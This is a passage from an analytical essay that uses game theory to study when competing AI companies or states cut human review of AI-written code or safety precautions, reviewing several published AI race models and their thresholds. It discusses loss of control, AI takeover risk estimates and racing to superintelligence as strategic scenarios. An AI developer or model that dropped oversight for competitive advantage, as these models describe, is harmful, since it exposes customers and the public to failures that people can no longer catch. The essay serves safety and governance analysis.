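| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8.24 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.24 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.16 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Being able to cut oversight by degrees leaves the companies worse off when their concern for relative standing is weak and better off when it is moderate. When concern is weak, almost all the damage to a company comes from its rival's cut, because the amount a company harms itself grows with the square of its cut, while the amount it harms its rival grows in proportion to the cut.

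The threshold disappears because the first small cut costs A almost nothing. This would be true even without the squared term, because when a company has set its review to maximize profit, slightly less review barely changes that profit. If the small reduction would still hurt a rival, even the slightest relative concern is enough to make it worthwhile. A company that fine-tunes its oversight would therefore probably cut it a little, and this may be hard to tell from a simple misjudgment.

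One-sided concern changes the graded choice in the same way as the all-or-nothing one. If each company puts a weight of 1/9 on being behind (equivalent to a λ of 0.1) and none on being ahead, A matches B's cut up to 0.2 and goes no further, so any shared cut from 0 (full review) to 0.2 is an equilibrium. If the 1/9 applies only to being ahead, one company cuts by 0.2 and the other keeps its full review. Friedman and Ostrov (2007), in *Conspicuous Consumption Dynamics*, found the same division in a large population of identical consumers who choose how much of their income to spend on display. When envy is the stronger motive, everyone ends up spending the same amount, and the starting point determines where in a range that amount falls. When pride is stronger, identical people spread out over different levels of spending, even if they all start at the same one. Friedman and Ostrov think envy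 is usually stronger, on the grounds that losses tend to weigh more than gains. If that held for A and B, a history of full review would help to keep full review in place.

A prize for coming first is more damaging when companies can cut by degrees. With the all-or-nothing choice, a bonus of $500,000 was far too small to matter. But if A can win it by cutting slightly more than B, each has a reason to cut a little more than the other, until the cost approaches the value of the prize and it would be better to cut nothing. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the loser also pays its bid. In equilibrium, each company picks its cut at random, so that the cost to itself is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $500,000. On average, each drops 47% of its review and ends with about $7.9 million before any bonus, a combined loss of over $4 million.

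We also shouldn't assume that a rises steadily with λ. Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2013), in *Competitiveness and R&D competition revisited*, model two firms that care about relative as well as absolute profit and choose how much to spend on research. The firms spend more when competition is weak or intense than when it is moderate. For A and B, λ affects only the cut. In a real market, a company that cared more about its rival would probably also change its prices and output, which would change what it loses and gains from a cut.

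### What brings a threshold back

A real tipping weight returns when A can't make a small cut. If A must either keep the whole review team or drop it, perhaps because half a team couldn't cover all the programming languages in use, its only choices are a = 0 and a = 1, and the tipping weight is again 1/4. If A has two teams that each handle half the changes and can drop them one at a time, it drops the first at a weight of 0.125 and the second at 0.375. With n equal steps, A takes the first at a weight of 0.25/n, so the tipping weight for starting to cut depends on how finely A can divide its oversight.

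A fixed cost has a similar effect. Suppose A advertises that a person reads every change, and would have to withdraw the claim after the first exception. At a weight of 0.1, the best cut improves A's utility by the equivalent of only $40,000, so losing $40,000 of business would be enough to prevent it. With a fixed cost of f, the tipping weight is √(2kf)/d, which reaches 0.25 when f is $250,000. A rule that makes the first unreviewed change expensive can therefore prevent cuts to review when relative concern is weak.

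Even the first small cut costs A money if A already reviews everything and would gain from still closer scrutiny. If the cost is 0.5a + 0.5a², which again comes to $1 million for cutting the whole review, A starts cutting at a weight of 0.125, cuts more as the weight rises, and has cut all review at 0.375.

Before calculating c/d for an oversight decision, it helps to identify the smallest possible cut and what the company would lose by making it. The ratio for dropping the whole review is a poor guide for a company that can quietly reduce the share it reads.

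### Two recent models of AI adoption

Two papers from 2026 include relative concern in models of how much people or institutions rely on AI, and how they model it affects what they can show.

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who choose what share of their mental work to hand to AI. Handing over more raises output now, but it erodes their own skill and leaves them with work they couldn't reproduce, check or correct without AI, which is the "debt" of the title. Each person's payoff is

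u = y − χ·max(0, average output − y)

where y is the person's own output. This is the version in which only falling behind hurts, with the average in place of a single rival. Meng looks for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Nobody is then below the average and nobody pays the penalty, and Meng notes that each person's condition for the best choice is the same as if χ were zero. Competitive pressure therefore has no effect on how much AI people use in the equilibrium that Meng solves for. Yet χ reappears in the tax on AI use that Meng proposes, as a charge for an "arms-race externality", the cost that each person's AI use imposes on others by raising the average.

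The kink in the payoff explains the mismatch, although Meng does not use it this way. Someone who uses more AI than everyone else gains only the extra output, while someone who uses less loses output and also incurs the penalty, so each lost unit of output lowers their payoff by 1 + χ. As with A and B, this produces a range of equilibria. In a one-off version of the choice, the lowest is the one Meng solves for, where χ has no influence. At the highest, everyone would like to rely on AI less, but nobody wants to be the first to fall below the average. The arms-race part of the tax is the right size to rule out the equilibria above the lowest one, but it is unnecessary if people are already at the lowest. The model supports a claim that competition can keep people relying heavily on AI, but it gives no weight at which competition would push them into doing so.

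Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, come closer to stating a threshold. Their subject is investment institutions that choose between AI and human analysts in pursuit of "alpha", the return an investor earns beyond the reward for bearing risk. AI systems trained on similar data tend to find the same opportunities, so the more institutions adopt AI, the faster those opportunities vanish. An institution that adopts AI receives its alpha, minus the cost of the AI, plus a career-concern term:

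γ(φ − benchmark)

Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, the benchmark is the share among the institution's peers, and γ is the strength of the concern. Meng and Chen state that when γ is above some threshold, there is an equilibrium in which institutions invest heavily in AI even though the marginal institution gains nothing from it after costs. They call this the Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

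The paper asserts that the threshold exists and sketches a proof, but gives no formula for it. Its definitions imply a condition on γ. The marginal institution is indifferent between AI and human analysts, and its alpha from AI only just covers the cost, so the career term alone has to make up for the alpha it could have earned with human analysts. If that alpha is worth $1 million and φ is 20 percentage points above the benchmark, γ has to be $5 million. This isn't yet a threshold, because φ depends on γ.

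Even with a formula, the threshold would measure something other than relative concern as A and B feel it. The career term rewards conformity, because it grows as more institutions use AI and an adopter receives it whether its returns are better or worse than everyone else's. A manager with a high γ wants to avoid standing out, and would avoid AI just as readily if few others used it. Meng and Chen's diagram of the game therefore has one stable equilibrium with low adoption and another with high adoption, separated by a tipping point. That tipping point is the share of institutions that have to adopt before the rest follow, as in an assurance game with many players, while λ* is how much a competitor has to mind its rival's success.

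Setting γ to zero, the check applied earlier to other models, removes only part of the adoption in this model. Institutions would still adopt AI as long as its advantage over human analysts exceeded its cost, but they would stop while the marginal adopter was still making money. Career concern therefore accounts for the last and most wasteful part of adoption in this model.

The empirical part of the paper doesn't show how strong the concern is in practice. Meng and Chen report that the similarity between institutions' portfolios rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024, and by 58% among adopters of AI. As they acknowledge, these figures come from simulated portfolios, which they calibrated to match the statistical properties of regulatory filings. Their table of calibrated parameters has no value for γ.

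## Adding harm that falls on everyone

In the example so far, a cut costs the company that makes it $1 million and its rival $4 million. Unreviewed code could also harm both companies equally. If one of A's AI agents caused a failure bad enough to make the news, customers might stop trusting AI-written software from any company, and a regulator might impose new costs on the whole industry. Suppose that dropping the review creates a 2% chance of such a failure, which would cost each company $100 million. The expected shared harm, h, is then $2 million per company.

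When A cuts, its own payoff changes by −(c + h) and B's by −(d + h), so

change in U = λ(d + h) − (c + h)

The cut pays when this is above zero, which gives a new tipping weight:

λ* = (c + h)/(d + h)

Like c/d, this formula does not come from a published model. With c at 1 and d at 4, it gives the following:

| Chance of a failure that a cut adds | h ($m) | λ* | Each ends with if both cut ($m) |
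|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.875 | −35 |

The last column assumes each cut adds its own risk, so two cuts double the harm. At a 20% risk, the race would ruin both companies, yet a company with a weight of 0.9 would still join it.

To see why, separate h from the rest of the expression:

change in U = (λd − c) − (1 − λ)h

A counts only a fraction 1 − λ of the shared harm, because the same harm also hits B, and A takes some satisfaction in that. At a weight of 0.5 it counts half. At 0.9 it counts ten cents in the dollar. A company with a weight of 1 cares only about the gap, and a loss that hits both companies equally leaves the gap as it was, so the harm has no effect on its choice. That is why λ* rises towards 1 but never passes it. (A company that wants a lead for the profits it will bring later may be different, since a disaster could destroy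 those too.)

The shared harm needed to stop A from cutting oversight is (λd − c)/(1 − λ). This is $2 million when the weight λ is 0.5, $26 million at 0.9 and $296 million at 0.99, and no amount is enough at 1.

Only harm that falls equally on the competitors belongs in h. If the failure also cost hospitals $1 billion and neither A nor B had to pay for it, the tipping weight would not change. If the expected damage were $2 million to A and $3 million to B, the extra $1 million would belong in d. λ* would then fall from 0.5 to 3/7, or about 0.43, because a disaster deters A less if it would hurt B more.

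Shared harm can also create a tipping weight where there was none. If cutting earned A $1 million, c would be −1 and A would cut even if it didn't care about B. With h at 2, the tipping weight is 1/6, so a company that cares only about its own payoff keeps its review. Most AI race models start from this position, in which racing benefits a company until one counts the harm from a catastrophe.

### When the second cut adds no harm

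Two cuts need not do twice as much shared harm as one. Suppose the regulator will impose rules that cost each company $2 million as soon as either of them drops its review, and will do nothing more if the other follows. If B keeps its review, A's cut triggers the rules, and the ratio is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5. If B has already cut, A's cut adds no shared harm, and the ratio returns to 0.25.

The tipping weight is again the larger of the two ratios, 0.5. But for weights between 0.25 and 0.5, A keeps its review if B keeps its own and cuts it if B cuts, which is an assurance game. The second cut can also do more harm than the first, for example if the industry could survive one unreliable supplier but not two. Exactly one company would then cut for weights between the two ratios.

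So h must be the harm that a cut adds, given what the rival is doing. Much of the disagreement among published models of AI races is about this point.

### How bad losing must be before racing pays

The two states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Pausing in this model does not prevent superintelligence. One of the two still gets there first, but a state that pauses does so with full safety. The model has these symbols:

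- Δ is the front-runner's lead in capability, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The larger σ is, the less a lead settles who wins.
- P is the front-runner's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 0.5 when there is no lead.
- s is the chance that a winner keeps control of its system: 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced.
- B is the boost from racing, (1 − s)/σ. (It has nothing to do with company B.)
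- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- C is what uncontrolled superintelligence costs each state, measured against a safe win. It can be greater than 1.

If the laggard pauses, racing raises the front-runner's chance of winning from P to P′, where P′ = P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)). Winning is worth W more than losing, so the benefit of racing is (P′ − P)W. The danger is that the front-runner wins and then loses control, which happens with probability P′(1 − s). It then forgoes the 1 it would have had from a safe win and suffers C as well. It should therefore pause if

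P′(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ (P′ − P)W

Dividing by P′ and rearranging gives the condition that Roussel and colleagues state:

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

They solve for C because they want to know how bad a catastrophe must be before states hold back. Solving for W shows how bad losing must be before racing pays:

W > (1 − s)(1 + C)/((1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)))

For two evenly matched states with σ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.39(1 + C). If losing control did no harm beyond the forgone win (C = 0), racing would be worthwhile once the loser missed out on more than 39% of the prize. If losing control were as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the threshold would be 77%. Once C is above 1.6, the right-hand side exceeds 1. W cannot exceed 1, so no defeat is bad enough to justify racing against a rival that pauses.

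Against a rival that races, the equivalent condition is

W > (1 − s)(1 + C)/(s(1 − P)(e^B − 1))

Here the right-hand side is only 0.10(1 + C). The rival may cause a catastrophe anyway, so a state that joins the race partly replaces the rival's risk with its own. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state pauses while its rival races only when C is above 8.9.

Evenly matched states therefore both race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. In between, they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world. When σ is 0.2, a head start has less effect on who wins, and the two limits fall to 0.8 and 2.2. A lead can make the two states choose differently. If σ is 0.1, Δ is 0.2 and C is 2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

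This model already includes some relative concern, since Roussel and colleagues list hostility among the things that W captures. That makes W hard to estimate, because it mixes what a state would lose with how much it minds the other side winning. Letting W stand for the material loss alone and giving the rival's payoff a weight of λ separates the two, though their paper does not do this. The difference between winning and losing then grows from W to (1 + λ)W, while the harm from catastrophe shrinks from C to (1 − λ)C. For evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the C needed to make a state pause when its rival pauses rises from 1.6 at a weight of 0 to 5.8 at 0.5 and 39 at 0.9. At a weight of 1, no catastrophe is bad enough to make a state pause, just as no shared harm is bad enough for A.

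### Why a bigger disaster may deter nobody

David Tan comes to a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work a person can. Whichever deploys first becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, q the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, S the follower's share of the value, and D the cost of a disaster to each state. Their payoffs are:

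Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the chance of safety is one half, deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1 and a disaster lowers every state's payoff by 20. A state does better by leading than by following once V is above 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V is above 22. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At a V of 10, for example, the leader expects to lose 6 but still deploys, because the follower expects to lose 10. If the harm to each state from a disaster rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss, without deterring any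 of them.

The result depends on the assumption that a state that waits always becomes the follower of a rival that deploys with the same odds of disaster. The state therefore never compares deploying with a world in which neither side deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. His own contrast with nuclear weapons shows why the assumption matters. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the cost of war.

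The same reasoning applies if the other AGI state would also wait. At a V of 10 and a D of 20, deploying is then worth −6 and waiting is worth 0. In the notation used for A and B, deploying first against a rival that is about to deploy has c = −4 and d = 4, with h = 0 because the risk of disaster exists either way. A state would therefore deploy first at any weight. Against a rival that would wait, c is still −4, but d is 0 and h is 10, so the tipping weight is 0.6. Below that weight, the two states are in an assurance game.

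Tan's states therefore ignore disaster for a different reason than A does at a weight of 1. At that weight, A cares only about the gap, so it ignores harm it causes if its rival suffers equally. Tan's states may care only about themselves, and they ignore the harm because they expect to suffer it anyway.

The assumption that both systems are equally likely to be safe also matters. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D makes it deploy sooner, because going first then reduces the risk. With D at 20, and chances of safety of 0.6 for its own system and 0.5 for the rival's, going first reduces the expected harm by 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if AGI had no value. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first, and a stronger one as D grew.

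Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters large enough to alarm people but not to end the race, will not slow it by themselves. This follows if each state is sure that the other will deploy. But if each would wait as long as the other did, a warning shot that raised both states' estimates of D could make restraint stable where deploying had been dominant.

Companies may face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

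### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think restraint is hopeless usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be very unstable because breaking out would be too easy and tempting. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, since a country cannot retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. In his view, deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

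The essay's answer is that a country that breaks out also suffers the catastrophe if it loses control. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, there is a probability p of doom for both. Otherwise, the builder wins and the other side loses as much as the builder gains. A self-interested country prefers to hold back while its rival does if p is above

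(gain from winning)/(gain from winning + loss from doom)

The threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a country whose rival is holding back is in no danger of losing.

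Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting AGI first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either of them accelerates, both pay the same cost, which Abraham and colleagues write as c but which is shared harm, h, in the notation used here. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore has an expected gain of

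g = (0.5 − x) × (payoff for coming first − payoff for coming second)

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.25, so g is 20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 20. If the harm is above 20, the game is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Despite their titles, the RAND report and the essay agree about the structure of the race. Both models produce a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from racing is larger than the expected harm, and an assurance game when it is smaller. Both also assume that a second racer adds no risk, which is why neither side can benefit from holding back once its rival is racing. They disagree about how large the harm is relative to the gain, which game theory can't settle.

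Neither model includes relative concern. In both, racing against a rival that holds back earns a country g, costs the rival g and exposes both to h. So c is −g, d is g, and

λ* = (h − g)/(h + g)

The tipping weight λ* is 0 if the harm equals the gain, 0.5 if it is three times the gain, and 0.8 if it is nine times. So two countries might agree about every risk, yet the self-interested one would be in an assurance game and the more envious one in a prisoner's dilemma. In the essay's case where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country will hold back if its rival does only when the chance of doom is above 10% at a weight of 0, 25% at 0.5 and 68% at 0.9. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that agreement should be possible on those estimates. That works if the people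 making the decision care little about who wins. With strong enough rivalry, Ash's "well north of 50%" would be about right, though he does not give rivalry as the reason.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a broader case for an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It argues that a race to superintelligence could start a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. The last harm falls on the country that wins rather than on everyone, so it belongs in c and does not cancel when a country cares only about the gap. If it is large enough to make c exceed d, it deters even a country with a weight of 1, which shared harm cannot do.

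Their argument also allows for racing. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10%.

The argument has continued through 2026. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. The table shows when each kind of claim is right, assuming that one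 cut or one racer is enough to cause all of the shared harm.

| | c | d | h | Relative weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's model, small harm | −20 | 20 | 10 | Any below 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| RAND's model, large harm | −20 | 20 | 60 | Below 0.5 | Assurance game |
| RAND's model, large harm | −20 | 20 | 60 | Above 0.5, below 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A and B's code review | 1 | 4 | 2 | Below 0.25 | Both keep the review |
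| A and B's code review | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Assurance game |
| A and B's code review | 1 | 4 | 2 | Above 0.5, below 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If a second racer added as much risk as the first, the assurance games would disappear, and restraint would be dominant below a weight of 0.5 in both the large-harm race and the code review. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility as an extension of their model. The essay's author similarly replies to a reader that restraint could become dominant when the chance of doom is high, if even the loser's AI could escape control and cause doom.

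In the AGI models, a self-interested country that expects its rival to race will race too. A self-interested company in A's position would still keep its review, because dropping the review would lose it money even without the shared harm.

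## More than two competitors, and what they know about each other

Suppose three more companies sell the same kind of software as A and B. A now has four rivals, and whether it benefits from dropping its code review depends on how the damage spreads among them and which of them A compares itself with.

### Comparing with the average rival

The simplest extension of the formula lets A compare itself with the average of its rivals:

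U = π(own) − λ·(average π of the rivals)

A still loses c by cutting oversight. If every rival loses d as a result, their average also falls by d, so A's utility changes by λd − c and the tipping weight is c/d, however many rivals there are. All the rivals could lose in this way if A's faster releases forced them to lower their prices.

If A wins customers instead, there may be only so much business to take, and the rivals share the loss. Let D be their total loss. Each of the n − 1 rivals then loses D/(n − 1), and

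λ* = c(n − 1)/D

No published model contains either result. In the table, c is 1 and each company starts with $10 million.

| Number of companies | λ* if every rival loses $4m | Each ends with if all cut ($m) | λ* if the rivals share a loss of $4m | Each ends with if all cut ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −7 | 1 | 5 |

When five companies share the market and the loss, A's cut costs A and each rival $1 million, so A gains no ground on the average rival. With six companies, A's cut would put it behind. A race among five would cost each company $5 million, because each of the five cuts costs every company $1 million, but no company with a weight below 1 would start the race.

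Every company bears the shared harm in full, so adding competitors doesn't reduce the harm to each. If each cut causes a shared harm of h, the tipping weight becomes (c + h)/(D/(n − 1) + h). When h is 2, the tipping weight is 0.5 for two companies, 0.75 for three and 1 for five.

The factor n − 1 appears because A compares itself with the average payoff of its rivals. If A cared about their combined payoff instead, the tipping weight for a shared loss would be c/D regardless of the number of rivals. If A cared only about B, the other three rivals would affect the tipping weight only by absorbing some of the damage. A cut that took $4 million from B alone would then have a tipping weight of 0.25, as in a market of two. A weight therefore means little unless we know which rivals the company compares itself with, and this may differ between companies in the same market.

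More rivals can also mean more customers to win. Suppose A's cut costs it $5 million, net of the wages it saves, and wins $2 million of business from each rival. With one rival, A loses $3 million and the rival loses $2 million, so the cut is not worthwhile at any weight below 1. With two rivals, A loses only $1 million and the tipping weight is 0.5. With three, A gains $1 million, so it has reason to cut even if it has no concern for relative standing. The formula for a fixed D leaves this possibility out, so it does not show that crowded markets are safe.

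### Snidal's argument about numbers

Snidal argued that concern with relative gains matters less as the number of states grows, but allowed that it could still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. A project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes his model as two states cooperating while others stay outside.

Lieshout's example shows how outsiders can make a state more willing to accept an agreement. The state expects 25 units from the agreement and its partner expects 60. Refusing gives up 25 to deny the partner 60, like a cut with a c of 25 and a D of 60. If these are the only two states, the state does better by refusing at any weight above 0.42. With one outsider, the partner's 60 raises the rivals' average by only 30, and the threshold is 0.83. With two outsiders it is 1.25, so even a state that cares only about its position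 relative to the average accepts the agreement. Snidal's conclusion and the formula for a shared loss therefore agree, at least in this simple version of his argument.

They also fail in the same case. The project summary on CORDIS reports that Snidal's conclusion is wrong for public goods, which benefit every state. The claim comes from the researcher's master's dissertation, but the arithmetic supports it. If the agreement gave 60 to every other state, the rivals' average would rise by 60 and the threshold would stay at 0.42 however many states there were. This corresponds to a cut that lowers every rival's payoff by d.

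Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objects to two other assumptions. He argues that states compare percentage gains instead of absolute ones, and that the number of states now rises mainly because existing states break up. Suppose both states in Lieshout's example start with 100 units, and the partner then splits into two states of 50. If one half signs the agreement and still gains 60 units, that is a 120% gain, and the average across the two halves is 60%, the same as before the split. So the threshold stays at 0.42 even though there are now three states. Mosher's point would apply better when a competition authority breaks up a company than when new companies enter a market.

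Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. According to Grieco and colleagues, Snidal answered in their 1993 exchange with a further proof, meant to show that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Averaging does seem a poor description of a state that fears one particular neighbour, because the existence of other states doesn't make that neighbour weaker.

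### A race in which nobody knows who is ahead

When cutting oversight is dominant, A doesn't have to guess what B will do. But in a race for a single prize, a competitor's best choice can depend on how far ahead or behind it is, and therefore on what it knows about its position.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build an AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

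The larger μ is, the less a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. If μ is 0.1, a team can make up for any lack of capability by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for at most a tenth of the possible range of capability.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth about AI research, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

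- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Wherever the best rival's capability lies, ε/μ is the chance that the team's own capability falls just short of it by less than ε.
- Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

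s = μ/(en)

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Full safety holds as long as e is no larger than

e* = μ/n

With μ at 1, the threshold is 0.5 for two teams, 0.33 for three and 0.2 for five. At an enmity of 0.4, two teams would take every precaution, while five would each choose a safety of 0.5 and have a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

### Why the two models disagree

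More competitors raise the tipping weight when companies share a fixed loss, but lower the enmity threshold in the race. The effects differ because A pays its $1 million whatever happens to its rivals, while a racing team is harmed by its own lower safety only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls as teams join. With five teams, another team wins four times out of five, and that team's precautions determine whether there is a disaster.

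They also differ in how they count a rival's success. When A compares itself with an average, harm to one rival counts for less if there are many rivals. In the race, a team loses the full e when a rival succeeds, no matter how many other teams also lost.

Making A's cost depend on winning would not by itself reverse the pattern. Suppose A pays $2 million for its cut with probability 1/n, while its rivals still share a loss of $4 million. The tipping weight is then 0.25 for two companies, 0.33 for three and 0.4 for five. It still rises, though more slowly than before, because the average rival's loss shrinks faster than A's expected cost.

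The companies' formula usually fits code review better, because every company runs its own software and bears the consequences of its own failures. The race would fit better if companies competed for one large contract and released their unreviewed code only after winning it.

### Enmity and relative weight

Enmity includes ordinary, selfish loss. If the winner takes the whole market, a team that doesn't care about its rivals still gets nothing when one of them succeeds, so its enmity is 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) builds on the same model and defines enmity as "the opportunity cost of losing the race", which even a purely self-interested state faces.

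The relative weight can be separated out for two teams, a step that neither paper takes. Let w be what a team loses, for itself alone, when its rival succeeds, so that its own payoff is 1 if it wins and 1 − w if it loses. Subtracting λ times the rival's payoff gives a utility of

- 1 − λ(1 − w) if the team succeeds,
- (1 − w) − λ if the rival succeeds,
- 0 after a disaster.

The difference between the two kinds of success is w(1 + λ). Enmity is that difference as a share of what the team's own success is worth:

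e = w(1 + λ)/(1 − λ(1 − w))

At a weight of 0, e equals w. If w is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 raises e to 0.5, and a weight of 1 raises it to 2. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1 because teams with such enmities would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. But any team that cares only about the gap has that preference, since a disaster leaves the two teams level and a rival's success puts it behind.

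With two teams and μ at 1, the threshold for e is 0.5, so at a w of 0.2 the tipping weight is also 0.5. If w were above 0.5, the teams would cut safety without any concern for relative standing. With five teams the threshold for e is only 0.2, which a w of 0.2 already reaches, so the tipping weight is zero. Setting enmity to zero in this model therefore removes the prize as well as the rivalry, so we can't use it to tell which of them was causing the race. An agreement to share the winner's gains, the subject of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), would affect the race by changing w.

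### When each team knows only its own capability

Now let each team learn its own capability but not anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability x chooses

s = x/(1 + e(n − 1))

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when even the best team is weak.

There is no positive value of e below which every team is fully safe. As e approaches zero, the safety of a team with capability x below 1 approaches x, not 1. The probability of disaster approaches 1 − nμ/(n + 1) if μ is below 1, and 1/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is 1 or more. This limit falls as μ rises but never reaches zero. For two teams, it is 2/3 when μ is 0.5, 1/3 when μ is 1, and 1/12 when μ is 2.

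This result holds even though teams with almost no enmity hardly care who wins. Suppose every team starts at full safety. A team with a capability near zero will almost certainly lose, so lowering its safety has almost no downside for it, and it gains a little if it overtakes a rival just above it. It therefore lowers its safety. A slightly stronger team might now lose to one that is weaker and more careless. It minds that even without enmity, because a careless winner may cause a disaster that hurts everyone. So it gives up some safety to stay ahead, and the same reasoning applies to the next team up.

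By the end, a team with a capability of 0.3 has a safety of about 0.3, and its score is close to zero, like that of every other team with a capability below 1. If it went back to full safety, its score would drop to −0.7 and it would lose to any of them, including one with a safety of 0.1, so its caution would make a disaster more likely. This matches the algebra, in which halving a very small e halves the gain from overtaking a rival but also packs the scores twice as closely together, so the same cut in safety overtakes twice as many rivals.

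Full safety is also an equilibrium when enmity, e, is exactly zero, because nobody gains by overtaking a careful rival, but it stops being one at any e above zero.

We can still calculate how much enmity, e, would raise the risk to a chosen level. For two teams with μ at 2, the probability of disaster is (1 + e)²/12. This is 8.3% when e is 0, passes 10% when e is about 0.1, and reaches 33% when e is 1.

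Adding teams can raise or lower the risk of disaster. At an enmity (e) of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if μ is 5. Armstrong and colleagues say extra teams make things better when capability matters a lot, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. They also say extra teams "certainly" make things worse when capability matters little, but by their own formula, five teams are safer than two even at a low μ if e is below 1/11.

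### When everyone knows who is ahead

If all the capabilities are public, only the two best teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and s the leader's safety. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or it can overtake. To overtake, it has to make up the difference in capability by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well. Overtaking pays if

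s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which means if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, just far enough to make overtaking pointless. If e is no larger than Δ, it can keep full safety.

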